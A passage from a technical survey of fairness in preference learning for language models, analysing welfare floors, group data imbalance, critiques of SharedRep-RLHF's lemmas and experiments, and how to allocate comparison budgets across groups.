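Here $F$ is the floor and $\pi_0$ is a reference policy, such as the current model. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from $\pi_0$, averaged over prompts, and $\eta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

The algorithm turns the constraint into a weight. For a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the policy that maximizes the objective plus $\lambda(V_2(\pi)-F)$ is

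$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R_1(s,a)+\lambda R_2(s,a)}{\eta}\Big).$$

The learner therefore only has to find the right $\lambda$. It starts at zero and stops if the estimated value to group 2 already meets the floor. Otherwise it repeats the update

$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \lambda + \frac{F - \hat V_2(\hat\pi_\lambda)}{L},$$

keeping $\lambda$ between 0 and an upper limit $\Lambda$. The constant $L$ keeps the steps small enough to converge. This procedure is gradient descent on the dual function, a convex function of $\lambda$ whose slope is $V_2(\pi_\lambda)-F$.

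For example, suppose answer A gives the two groups values (1, 0) and answer C gives them (0, 1). Let the reference policy choose each answer with probability 1/2, and set $\eta = 0.2$ and $F = 0.4$. At $\lambda = 0$ the policy almost always chooses A, and group 2's value is 0.007. At $\lambda = 0.92$ the policy chooses C 40% of the time, which raises group 2's value to the floor of 0.4.

### How reward errors affect the multiplier

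Now suppose the learner overestimates group 2's reward for C as 1.1. It chooses $\lambda = 0.81$ and answers C only 36% of the time. Group 2's estimated value is 0.40, but its true value is 0.36, so the policy misses the floor by 0.04.

If the learner instead overestimates group 1's reward for A as 1.1, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises to 1.02, and group 2 still gets exactly 0.40. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ until group 2's estimated value reaches the floor, so an error in group 1's reward changes $\lambda$ but doesn't cause a shortfall for group 2.

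The theory makes the same distinction. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ bound the errors in the two estimated rewards over all prompts and responses. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors in the weights, and let $B$ bound the length of each weight vector. At a fixed $\lambda$, the error in the slope of the dual function is at most

$$\varepsilon_2 + \min\Big\{2B,\; \frac{B}{\eta}\,(e_1+\lambda e_2)\Big\}.$$

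The second term arises because the estimated rewards lead to a different policy. It can be large when $\eta$ is small, so the multiplier can be quite inaccurate. But for the policy the learner returns, the error in group 2's value is at most $\varepsilon_2$.

After $T$ updates, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guarantees are

$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon_2 + \frac{L\Lambda}{T+1}, \qquad \text{loss} \le \min\Big\{2\varepsilon_1,\; \frac{\varepsilon_1^2}{2\eta}\Big\} + \Lambda\varepsilon_2.$$

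The loss is the highest objective value among policies that meet the floor, minus the learned policy's objective value. It can be negative because the learned policy may miss the floor and serve group 1 better. An error in group 1's reward contributes to the loss through its square when the error is small relative to $\eta$. An error in group 2's reward contributes in proportion to $\Lambda$.

The size of $\Lambda$ depends on how high the floor is. If some policy exceeds the floor by $\kappa$, the multiplier is at most the difference between the best unconstrained objective and that policy's objective, divided by $\kappa$. In the example, this limit is 1.7 for a floor of 0.4 and 10 for a floor of 0.9.

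To remove the shortfall, a second algorithm raises the floor by $\varepsilon_2$ and finds the multiplier by bisection. The true value to group 2 is then at least $F$ with probability $1-\delta$. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets the raised floor on the estimated rewards, it returns none. The table shows what is lost by raising the floor in the example when both error bounds are 0.05, the estimates happen to be exact and the bisection has converged.

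| Floor for group 2 | Actual loss | Bound using the multiplier found | Bound using the limit on the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 2.0 |

The last column comes from the theorem's final bound and is useless for the higher floor, since group 1's value can't exceed 1. The bound in the third column is an intermediate step in the proof of the same theorem. The learner can compute it after running the algorithm, and it is within about a factor of two of the actual loss.

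Making $\varepsilon_2$ as small as 0.05 takes a lot of data. Latham and Moharrami give the rate $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(Ns)}$, apart from constants and the logistic curvature factor, where $s$ is the variance of the feature differences in the least-covered direction. They note that $s$ is at most $2/d$ when features have length at most 1, so the number of comparisons needed grows as $d^2$. With 100 features, an error of 0.05 needs about two million comparisons from each group, even before the curvature factor. An error bound for the returned policy alone may be much smaller than this bound over all responses.

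### Choosing the floor

A floor of 0.4 has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point of group 2's rewards. Latham and Moharrami mention an alternative that avoids this problem, namely to require a minimum gain over the reference policy:

$$V_2(\pi) - V_2(\pi_0) \ge F'.$$

Adding a constant to group 2's rewards does not affect the constraint, even if the constant differs between prompts. If $F' = 0$, the constraint requires group 2 to be at least as well off as under the current model, and the unit of reward does not matter either. The constraint then does not depend on how consistently group 2 answers, an advantage over both max-min and leximin. But it does little for a group that the current model serves badly.

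Both kinds of floor apply to an average over prompts, so the protected group can still do badly on a particular topic. The theorems also assume that the learner can compute expectations exactly, which is realistic for a short list of candidate responses but not for all the responses a language model could write.

In simulations with known rewards, 100 prompts and 10 responses per prompt, both the shortfall and the loss approached zero as the number of comparisons rose to 3,000. The experiment on human data is weaker evidence about groups. It uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose labels record which of two responses is safer and which is more helpful. The experiment maximizes safety subject to a floor on helpfulness. On the test data, the average helpfulness score was −0.629, above the floor of −0.647. That score comes from the fitted reward model, so the result shows that the optimization works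 but not that any group of people was better off.

The method extends to several groups, with one multiplier for each floor, but a single policy must then meet every floor. Max-min welfare is the highest common floor that one policy can meet for every group. If the common floor is set at that level, no policy can exceed it for every group, so $\kappa$ is zero and the bound on the multipliers is infinite. The guarantees therefore apply only to common floors below the max-min level. The convergence rates for a single multiplier also don't carry over to several.

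### What each target promises a small group

| Target | If the small group is the worst off | If another group is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | Close to the best achievable minimum | At least about the same minimum |
| Leximin, with exact group values | The best achievable minimum | Its value can't rise unless an equally or worse-off group loses |
| Leximin, with estimated group values | Close to the best achievable minimum | A similar bound for the second-lowest value, none for higher ones |
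| Certified floor | At least its floor | At least its floor |

If group 3 in the earlier example is the small group, max-min guarantees it about 0.51, although A would give it 0.95. A floor of 0.80 for group 3 rules out always answering B, which falls 0.27 below the floor. Detecting a shortfall of that size takes far fewer comparisons than detecting the 0.01 difference that decides between A and B under leximin. The other groups lose little under a policy that answers A 64% of the time and B otherwise, which gives about (0.50, 0.51, 0.80).

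A welfare floor requires someone to identify the protected group in advance and justify the floor's value, whereas max-min protects whichever group turns out to be worst off. A small group may also supply so few comparisons that $\varepsilon_2$ is large. The conservative algorithm then raises the floor so much that it may return no policy, even when some policy meets the original floor.

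## Unequal data across groups

Most of the bounds so far assume that every group supplies the same number of comparisons, $n$, which is rarely true of real datasets. Zhong and colleagues note in one parenthetical remark that if group $m$ supplies $n_m$ comparisons, their results still hold with $n$ replaced by the smallest $n_m$.

They give no proof, but one is easy for a learner that discards data. The learner drops comparisons at random until every group has as many as the smallest group, and the equal-count theorems then apply directly. Keeping the extra comparisons should only help.

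The rule can still be very conservative. The theorem for shared low-rank structure requires many more than $d$ comparisons from each group, so with 100 features, the guarantee fails for every group if one group has only 100 comparisons. The rule also affects which policy the learner chooses. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhong and colleagues gives each group a confidence set, which contains all the reward weights that are still plausible given the group's comparisons, and picks the policy whose lowest welfare over these sets is highest. The error bound determines the size of each set. A group with 10,000 comparisons would get a set as wide as that of a group with 100, and the learner would treat the first group's well-established preferences as uncertain.

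### Counts of 10,000, 1,000 and 100

Suppose three groups supply 10,000, 1,000 and 100 comparisons and, ignoring constants and differences in coverage, the estimate of each group's value is off by at most $e_m = 1/\sqrt{n_m}$. The error bounds are then 0.010, 0.032 and 0.100.

A pessimistic learner scores each policy as if every group's value were $e_m$ below its estimate, and picks the policy with the highest score. The chosen policy's true welfare is at least its score, which is at least the score of the best policy $\pi^\star$. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the true welfare of $\pi^\star$ and its score. That score understates each group's value by at most $2e_m$, because the estimate can be $e_m$ too low and the learner subtracts another $e_m$.

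Under utilitarian welfare, the understatements average:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M e_m.$$

Under max-min welfare, a group's error matters only if it could make that group look worse off than the group at the bottom. Let $g_m$ be group $m$'s lead over the worst-off group under $\pi^\star$. Then

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \max_m\,(2e_m - g_m).$$

Zhong and colleagues use a similar proof, with the average group error for utilitarian welfare and the largest group error for max-min welfare, but they do not subtract the lead $g_m$. For Nash welfare, they bound the loss by the average error times a constant that grows as the lowest possible group value approaches zero.

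The table shows the bounds when the worst-off group gets 0.6 under the best policy and the other two get 0.9.

| Welfare function | Worst-off group has 100 comparisons | Worst-off group has 10,000 comparisons | Smallest count used for every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Nash | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Max-min | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

For utilitarian welfare, the smallest-count rule more than doubles the bound, and the exaggeration grows with the number of groups. With 19 groups of 10,000 comparisons each and one of 100, the bound is 0.03, but the rule still gives 0.20. In the three-group case, however, the smallest group accounts for 71% of the utilitarian bound, so its error matters even after averaging.

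For max-min welfare, the rule is exact if the smallest group is the worst off, and ten times too large if the largest group is. The second case may be uncommon because, when policies can be randomized, the max-min policy often raises the worst-off group's welfare until it ties with another group's. If a small group is part of the tie, its welfare has no margin above the minimum to keep its estimation error from affecting the bound.

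Nash welfare is more sensitive to errors about groups with low values. If the group with 100 comparisons has a value of 0.3 instead of 0.6, its error could reduce its pessimistic value to 0.1, and the Nash bound rises from 0.12 to 0.20.

These figures average the groups with equal weight, which Zhong and colleagues describe as a normative choice. If utilitarian welfare instead weighted the groups by their number of comparisons, perhaps because those numbers reflect population, the bound would fall to 0.03. The small group's error would then add little to the bound, but its interests would also count for little in the welfare measure.

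### Few comparisons, poor coverage and low weight

A group with many comparisons can also be badly served if few of them cover the responses the policy must choose between. Suppose the choice is between A and B, and only 10 of group 1's 10,000 comparisons are of that pair, while group 2 supplied 100 comparisons, all of A and B. If both groups are nearly indifferent, the comparisons of A and B alone give a standard error of about 0.63 for group 1's reward gap and 0.20 for group 2's. Group 1's estimate is therefore less accurate unless the features carry information over from other pairs. Another 10,000 comparisons with the same mix of pairs would add only 10 of A and B. The coverage coefficient $C^\star$ reflects this problem, but the comparison count $n_m$ does not.

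Low weight is a problem only when the learner fits one reward to all the groups' comparisons. With the counts above, group 1 supplies 90% of the pooled data and group 3 less than 1%. A thousand times as much data in the same proportions would make each group's preferences easy to estimate separately, but the pooled reward would still mostly reflect group 1.

The learner can give the groups equal weight in the pooled fit by counting each of group 3's comparisons 100 times as heavily as one of group 1's, but the fit then depends on a few noisy answers. For estimating an average across groups, the 11,100 comparisons then give only about as much precision as 811 equally weighted ones.

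### How SharedRep-RLHF works

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address the case where the worst-off group has few comparisons. They repeated the movie-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues, whose method maximizes the lower of two separately estimated rewards, and varied the minority's share of the data. The minority came close to parity with the majority only when it supplied about 20% of the comparisons.

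Their remedy is a version of the shared structure discussed earlier. Each group's weights have the form

$$\theta_m = \Psi w_m,$$

where the matrix $\Psi$ has $r$ columns that all groups share. The entries of $w_m$ are nonnegative and add up to one, so every group's reward is a weighted average of the same $r$ basic rewards. Groups can still have opposite preferences, because two columns can point in opposite directions. In a language model, $\Psi$ is an extra linear layer on top of the frozen final layer, and each group has its own output neuron above it.

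The learner fits $\Psi$ and all the $w_m$ together by maximum likelihood on the $N$ comparisons. It then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\min_m \hat V_m(\pi) \;-\; e\,\Gamma(\pi) \;-\; \eta\,D(\pi,\pi_0).$$

The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$. The middle term adds pessimism, where $e$ is the error bound for the weights and $\Gamma(\pi)$ is large when the dataset has little information about the responses $\pi$ gives.

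The theory rests on a lemma about the estimation error. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all $N$ feature differences, from every group. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the lemma states, every group satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta_m - \theta_m\|_{\Sigma + I/N} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2} + B^2\Big)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the curvature constant from the single-group bound and $B$ limits the length of the columns of $\Psi$. Separate estimation has $n_m$ in place of $N$. A group that supplies 1% of the data would thus gain a factor of ten in accuracy.

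### A group's own weights need its own answers

The lemma can't be true as stated, because it gives every group the same shrinking error bound, even a group with no comparisons. That group's $w_m$ does not appear in the likelihood, so every choice of $w_m$ fits the data equally well, however many comparisons the other groups provide.

A group with only a few comparisons has nearly the same problem. Suppose the learner knows $\Psi$ exactly and $r = 2$. Since the weights add up to one, each group has one unknown number, which 100 comparisons determine with an error of about 0.1, ignoring constants. With 20 features and the 11,100 comparisons of the three-group case, the lemma's rate is $\sqrt{20/11{,}100}$, or about 0.04. The lemma therefore implies that a learner that doesn't know $\Psi$ can achieve a smaller error than is possible for one that does.

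The mistake is in the appendix proof. It starts correctly, from a sum over groups in which each group has its own error vector $\hat\theta_m - \theta_m$. It then takes this vector outside the sum, as if all groups had the same one, which is valid only when there is a single group. A correct argument bounds an average in which each group counts in proportion to its data:

$$\sum_{m=1}^M \frac{n_m}{N}\,\|\hat\theta_m-\theta_m\|^2_{\Sigma_m}.$$

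This average can shrink as $1/N$, but it is a poor guide to the error for a small group. In the three-group case, if each group's squared error is $1/n_m$, the square root of the average is 0.016, while the smallest group's error is 0.1.

Sharing can still help a small group, though less than this. If the other groups' data already determined the shared directions, group $m$'s comparisons would only be needed to estimate its $r$ coefficients, and the error would be of order $\sqrt{r/n_m}$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n_m}$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 5$, 100 comparisons would then be as useful as 20,000 are without sharing. The theorem of Zhong and colleagues does not cover a group with so few comparisons. The gain also disappears if the group cares about something that no other group's answers reveal, as the screen-reader users in the earlier example do.

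The error in the lemma also weakens the algorithm's pessimism. Both $e$ and $\Gamma(\pi)$ are the same for every group and come from the pooled data. If the majority has compared a response 1,000 times and the minority never has, the algorithm treats that response as well covered for both groups. A separate penalty for each group, based on its own comparisons, would avoid this.

Mukherjee and colleagues also present a theorem stating that shared estimation gives each group a better policy than separate estimation does. The guaranteed advantage is proportional to $\xi_m$, minus a term that vanishes as $N$ grows. They define $\xi_m$ through the smallest reward gaps possible under any parameters in the model, and assume that it is positive. But the model allows $\Psi = 0$, which gives all responses the same reward, so $\xi_m$ is always zero. This violates the assumption, and with $\xi_m = 0$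 the theorem guarantees no advantage.

### Entropy does not identify the worst-off group

The sample complexity bound, measured in comparisons, is the larger of two terms. One grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, as it does for a single reward function. The max-min objective introduces the other, which depends on how easily the learner can identify the worst-off group.

To measure this, the paper considers the policy that would be best if only group $m$ mattered,

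$$\pi_m(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{R_m(s,a)/\eta}.$$

The entropy of $\pi_m$ measures how evenly $\pi_m$ spreads probability over responses. A second lemma states that the worst-off group under the max-min policy is the one whose $\pi_m$ has the highest entropy. The difficulty of the problem depends on the gap $\Delta$, the smallest difference in entropy between the worst-off group and any other.

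Adding a constant to one group's rewards shows that the lemma is false. The constant cancels in the formula for $\pi_m$, so the entropy stays the same, but the group's value rises under every policy. For example, let one prompt have responses A and C, equally likely under $\pi_0$, and set $\eta = 1$. Group 1 assigns them rewards of 2 and 0, and group 2 assigns them 0 and 1. The entropies are 0.37 and 0.58, so by the lemma group 2 is worst off. Adding 10 to both of group 2's rewards makes group 1 the worst off, but group 2 still has the higher entropy.

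The lemma fails even without the added constant. With the original rewards, the max-min policy answers A a third of the time and gives both groups the same average reward, 0.67, although their entropies differ.

The proof loses the constant at an identifiable step. Write $Z_m(s)$ for the sum over responses of $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{R_m(s,a)/\eta}$. Then

$$V_m(\pi) - \eta\,D(\pi,\pi_0) \;=\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_s[\log Z_m(s)] \;-\; \eta\,D(\pi,\pi_m).$$

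The proof drops the term with $Z_m$, although that term differs between groups and includes any constant added to group $m$'s rewards. A later step replaces an average under the max-min policy with the entropy of $\pi_m$, which is correct only if the two policies are the same.

The conference version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026), acknowledges that comparisons leave a free constant for each group, but argues that linear rewards make the groups comparable. However, the level of a linear reward depends on the origin of the feature map, as explained earlier, and moving that origin does not change any entropy. The lemma therefore also fails for linear rewards.

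### The learner need not know who is worst off

Suppose for the moment that the lemma were true. If $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses, the second requirement grows as

$$\frac{1}{\eta^2}\Big(\frac{\log|\mathcal Y| + 2}{\Delta}\Big)^4$$

for large gaps. For $\Delta$ below $\frac{2}{e}(\log|\mathcal Y|+2)$, which is the usual case, there is a further factor of roughly the fourth power of a logarithm. With 1,000 possible responses and a gap of 0.1, the part that depends on $\Delta$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ is already about 2.6 trillion. The experiments use $\eta = 0.05$, which multiplies this by 400.

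If we split the worst-off group into two identical halves, the entropy gap becomes zero, so the requirement becomes infinite. But the split doesn't change the welfare of any policy or the best choice.

The gap term arises because the proof treats correct and incorrect identification of the worst-off group as separate cases, and then requires enough data to rule out the incorrect one. But a learner with accurate estimates confuses two groups only when their values are close, and then it loses little by confusing them. If every estimated group value is within $e$ of the truth, the estimated minimum is also within $e$ of the true minimum, whichever group attains it. Maximizing the estimated minimum therefore loses at most $2e$. The penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$ is known and identical for all groups, so it doesn't affect this argument.

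The max-min proof of Zhong and colleagues uses the same fact and does not require a gap between groups. Estimating every group's value to within 0.05 is enough to come within 0.1 of the best minimum, and the number of comparisons grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the allowed error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The worst-off group needs to be identified only for other purposes, such as publishing the result or directing help outside the model. If two groups' values differ by 0.01, identifying the worse-off one requires estimates accurate to about 0.005, however good the policy already is.

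### Experiments with a simulated minority

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with max-min training on separate reward models in three experiments, each with a simulated majority and minority. In the first, a GPT-2 model continued movie reviews from the IMDb dataset, given their first two to eight tokens. The majority wanted short text, while the minority's score gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the second, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Both groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the remaining 80% to brevity, and the minority to detailed explanation in a Socratic style.

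The table shows the average true scores on test prompts. "Separate" and "shared" refer to the reward models.

| Minority's share | IMDb minority: separate / shared | IMDb majority: separate / shared | GSM8K minority: separate / shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.445 / 0.693 | 0.239 / 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 / 0.690 | 0.567 / 0.670 | 0.137 / 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.592 / 0.767 | 0.194 / 0.293 |
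| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 / 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.523 / 0.750 | 0.296 / 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808 for the IMDb minority, 0.848 for the IMDb majority and 0.415 for the GSM8K minority.

On IMDb, the shared model outperformed the separate models at every minority share. With a 1% minority, it closed 44% of the gap between the separate models and the policy trained on true scores. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize the minority's score, but with separate reward models the majority had the lower score in every row. At 1%, the shared model raised the lower of the two scores, which max-min welfare maximizes, from 0.445 to 0.687. This is more than twice the improvement in the minority's score. The majority probably scored low with separate models because a poor model of the minority's reward made the policy worse for both groups.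 The majority's own reward model is a less likely cause, since the majority supplied 99% of the data.

On GSM8K, the shared model did better than separate models when the minority's share was 10% or less, and worse at 15% and 20%. The win rate, the proportion of prompts on which a policy scores higher than the policy trained on true scores, followed the same pattern. The minority win rate was 25% for the shared model and 5% for separate models at a 5% share, compared with 23% and 32% at a 20% share. The reversal may occur because sharing helps when the minority has too little data of its own and hurts once it has enough.

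The GSM8K scores are too erratic to establish that. With separate models, the minority scored higher at a 1% share than at 5%, although it had a fifth of the data. With the shared model, it scored lower at 20% than at 1%. No theory of estimation error predicts that a group scores worse when it supplies more comparisons. The reported margins of 0.002 to 0.004 are far too small to explain these swings, so they probably do not include the variation between training runs.

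The third experiment used 10,000 dialogues from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The minority cared only about helpfulness, and the majority gave 70% weight to harmlessness. With a 1% minority, the shared model raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Here the majority was the worse-off group, so the shared model did worse than separate models by the max-min standard.

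It is also unclear why sharing helped where it did. There were only two groups, and the main results use $r = 2$ for IMDb and $r = 16$ for GSM8K. When $\Psi$ has at least as many columns as there are groups, it can contain each group's weight vector. If the features are also frozen, as in the theory, the shared model can represent the same pairs of rewards as two separate models, so the two methods have the same best fit to the data.

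The gains may therefore come from how the models were trained. The reward models for IMDb were trained on five passes through the data in batches of 512. If each of the 25,000 training reviews yields one comparison, a 1% minority has about 250, which fit in a single batch. A separate model for the minority would get five updates, while the shared layer would get more than 200. Training the separate model for longer might have closed much of the gap. A separate-model baseline with as many updates as the shared layer would test this.

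Simulated groups let experimenters measure how well a policy serves each group, because they know the true scores, and change the minority's share while holding its preferences fixed. The IMDb results show that a severe shortage of data can hurt both groups under one realistic training procedure, and that a shared layer can reduce the harm.

However, the experimenters also decided what the groups had in common. They made brevity or correctness count for both groups, and a real minority may not share as much with the majority. They assigned comparisons to groups at random, so both groups judged the same kinds of responses. The experiments therefore test what happens when a group provides few comparisons, but not what happens when its comparisons miss some kinds of responses.

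The simulated answers also had no noise, so the response with the higher score always won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, perfectly consistent answers push the estimated reward gaps toward infinity, so the gaps' actual size depends on how long training lasts. A group with less data gets fewer updates and may end up with smaller reward gaps for that reason alone. Max-min training compares the two groups' rewards directly, so the minority's share of the data could affect which group the policy favors even if both reward models ranked every pair of responses correctly.

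## Choosing which groups to ask for more comparisons

The bounds so far assume a fixed dataset. A developer who can pay for more comparisons must also decide which groups to ask, and the best choice depends on the welfare function.

### Splitting a budget between two groups

Suppose that $n_m$ comparisons from group $m$ give an estimate of the group's value with standard error $\sigma_m/\sqrt{n_m}$. The noise level $\sigma_m$ can differ between groups because large reward gaps are harder to estimate. With $k$ comparisons of two responses, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $2/\sqrt k$ when the gap is near zero and about $6/\sqrt k$ when it is 3.5.

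Take $\sigma_1 = 2$, $\sigma_2 = 6$ and a budget of 4,000 comparisons. For average welfare with independent errors, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac14\Big(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_2}\Big).$$

One more comparison from group $m$ lowers this by about $\sigma_m^2/(4n_m^2)$. At the best split, this reduction is the same for both groups, so $n_m$ is proportional to $\sigma_m$, and group 2 gets three times as many comparisons as group 1.

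For max-min welfare, suppose the two groups tie for worst off. An error about either group can then change the estimated minimum, so the learner should make the larger of the two standard errors as small as possible. The best split makes the standard errors equal, so $n_m$ is proportional to $\sigma_m^2$ and group 2 gets nine times as many comparisons as group 1.

| Comparisons from groups 1 and 2 | Standard error, group 1 | Standard error, group 2 | Standard error of the average |
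|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 0.045 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 and 3,000 (best for the average) | 0.063 | 0.110 | 0.063 |
| 400 and 3,600 (best for the minimum) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.071 |

The smallest-count rule would produce the equal split, which is the worst of the three for the minimum. If group 2's comparisons cost four times as much as group 1's, the best ratio for average welfare falls from 3 to 1.5, but the best ratio for max-min welfare stays at 9.

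A learner who wants the best guarantee for average welfare, rather than the lowest typical error, should choose another split. The utilitarian bound in the previous section adds the groups' errors without letting them cancel. Minimizing that sum makes $n_m$ proportional to $\sigma_m^{2/3}$, which gives about 1,300 and 2,700 comparisons.

The max-min split also changes if the groups do not tie. Suppose group 1 is worse off by 0.2 under the best policy. If we set $e_m$ to one standard error in the earlier bound, $\max_m(2e_m - g_m)$, the best split gives group 1 about 2,200 comparisons instead of 400. The learner therefore needs to know roughly which group is worst off before it can divide the budget well, which is a reason to collect comparisons in stages.

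### Sampling until the bounds are tight enough

Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, analyzes staged sampling for a planner who can compute each model's utility on every sampled example. Cousins's main concern is that such a planner overfits to small groups, so a policy can look fair on the training data and still serve a small group badly. Suppose 100 policies all give a small group a true value of 0.5, and the estimates of these values are independent, each with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.75. If this group is the worst off under every policy, a max-min planner picks the policy with that estimate and overestimates the group's value by about 0.25. With 100 times as much data, the highest estimate would be about 0.525.

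The remedy is enough data from each group. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the planner chooses among $H$ models, the bounds in the paper imply that

$$n_m \ge \frac{\log(2MH/\delta)}{2e_m^2}$$

examples from each group $m$ keep every model's estimated value to that group within $e_m$ of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all groups together. For three groups, 1,000 models, $\delta = 0.05$ and an error of 0.05, this is about 2,340 examples per group. A second bound uses the variance of the utilities. If their standard deviation within a group is at most 0.1 under every model, about 220 examples from that group are enough.

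To bound welfare, Cousins replaces each group's estimate by its lower or upper limit. The same limits show where more data would help. For losses, the paper derives the approximate gain from one more sample, and the corresponding formula for the lower limit on welfare is

$$\frac{w_m e_m}{2n_m}\Big(\frac{V_m}{W_p}\Big)^{p-1},$$

where $w_m$ is the group's weight in the welfare function. Suppose two groups have values of 0.3 and 0.9 but the same weight, error and number of samples. A sample from the poorer group is worth the same as one from the richer group at $p=1$, three times as much at $p=0$ and nine times as much at $p=-1$. At $p=1$, following this rule in the two-group example leads to the split of 1,300 and 2,700.

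The paper's progressive sampling algorithms stop when the chosen model is provably close to the best. They check only at planned sample sizes, which grow by a constant factor, and divide the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among the checks, because a planner who checked after every sample and stopped at the first good result would sometimes stop by luck. Using ten checks raises the required number of examples, 2,340, by only about 20%. When the planner can choose the group, the algorithm samples the one with the largest estimated improvement per unit of cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final model's welfare is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. The theorem does not bound how many samples are saved by choosing groups this way.

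The stopping rule works with any valid error bounds, so a learner could use it with bounds for rewards estimated from comparisons. But the sample sizes above do not apply to this case, because a comparison does not show the utility of either response.

### Buying human answers where AI predictions are poor

A developer can reduce costs by letting a language model predict most answers and paying people for the rest. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies whose answers to buy. It uses personas, which are individuals described by a written profile. For every persona and prompt, a base model predicts the probability that the persona prefers the first of two responses. The learner can replace a fixed number of these predictions with true answers.

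A persona's utility $U_i$ is 1 minus the average squared error of its predictions, and true answers count as having no error. The learner chooses which answers to buy so as to maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + 0.5)^p}{p},$$

with a logarithm in place of the power at $p = 0$. Members of a designated target group can have a larger weight $w_i$. The gain from one answer is roughly proportional to

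$$\text{expected squared error}\times w_i\times(U_i+0.5)^{p-1},$$

so a lower $p$ favors personas whose preferences the base model predicts poorly. Three other language models estimate the expected errors, since the learner does not know the true answers in advance. Buying the answer with the largest estimated gain each time is exactly optimal for the estimated welfare, because each further answer from the same persona adds no more than the one before.

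Ding and colleagues prove that maximizing average utility can fail to meet a requirement even when the budget is large enough to meet it. In their proof, two people have one comparison each, and the budget covers one answer. Suppose their initial utilities are 0.4 and 0.2, and an application requires the first person's utility to reach 1. Asking the first person gives (1, 0.2), which meets the requirement. Asking the second gives (0.4, 1), which doesn't meet it but has the higher average, so the learner asks the second. If the learner maximizes a weighted average instead, it asks the first person when that person's weight is more than 4/3 of the second's.

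More generally, suppose everyone belongs to exactly one subgroup, and some purchase within the budget meets a minimum average utility for each subgroup. Then there are positive weights, equal within each subgroup, for which at least one welfare-maximizing purchase at $p=1$ meets all the minimums. However, the right weights depend on the true prediction errors, and another purchase with the same welfare may fail to meet the minimums.

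Another theorem guarantees the max-min purchase for any weights if $p$ is sufficiently negative and that purchase is unique. The required $p$ can be far more negative than the −5 used in the experiments. With 75 equally weighted personas, the theorem requires $p$ below about −6,000 if the lowest utility among them is 0.900 for the best purchase and 0.899 for the next best.

The main experiments cover four regional collections, each with 67 to 77 synthetic personas and more than 600 comparisons per persona. Language models also generated the answers treated as true. The learner requested 20% of these answers, and the target group was a random tenth of the personas. The table shows utilities for the African collection, in percent.

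| Answers bought | All personas | Lowest tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random 20% | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Chosen 20%, equal weights, $p=1$ | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Chosen 20%, target weight doubled, $p=-5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Requesting answers at random removes about a fifth of the error because it fills in a fifth of the answers, while careful selection removes nearly half. The weights have a strong effect. Across the four collections, doubling the target group's weight at $p=1$ raised its utility by 9 to 10 points and gave it over a third of the budget. Lowering $p$ from 1 to −5 with equal weights raised the utility of the lowest tenth by at most 0.3 points.

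This utility measures the accuracy of the labels, which can differ from what matters for a policy. If a persona is indifferent between two responses, a prediction of 50% is correct but still has an expected squared error of 0.25. The learner may therefore request a comparison whose answer is random, even though the choice between those responses makes no difference to the persona.

Ding and colleagues also trained policies on the completed datasets with direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. With the doubled weight and $p=-5$, collecting 20% of the answers recovered 75% to 86% of the gain in average prediction accuracy from having all of them. Choosing the comparisons the base model was least certain about, with the same welfare weights, recovered 40% to 49%.

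The choice of welfare function made little difference to accuracy after training. In two collections, each accuracy measure differed by at most 0.13 points across four welfare settings for personas included in the training data, while the gains over choosing comparisons at random were at least 0.37 points. The welfare function probably mattered little because all personas share one model, so answers collected from one persona also improve predictions for others. These results support choosing comparisons carefully, but they are weak evidence that using welfare weights in data collection leads to a fairer policy.

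### How much adaptive sampling can save

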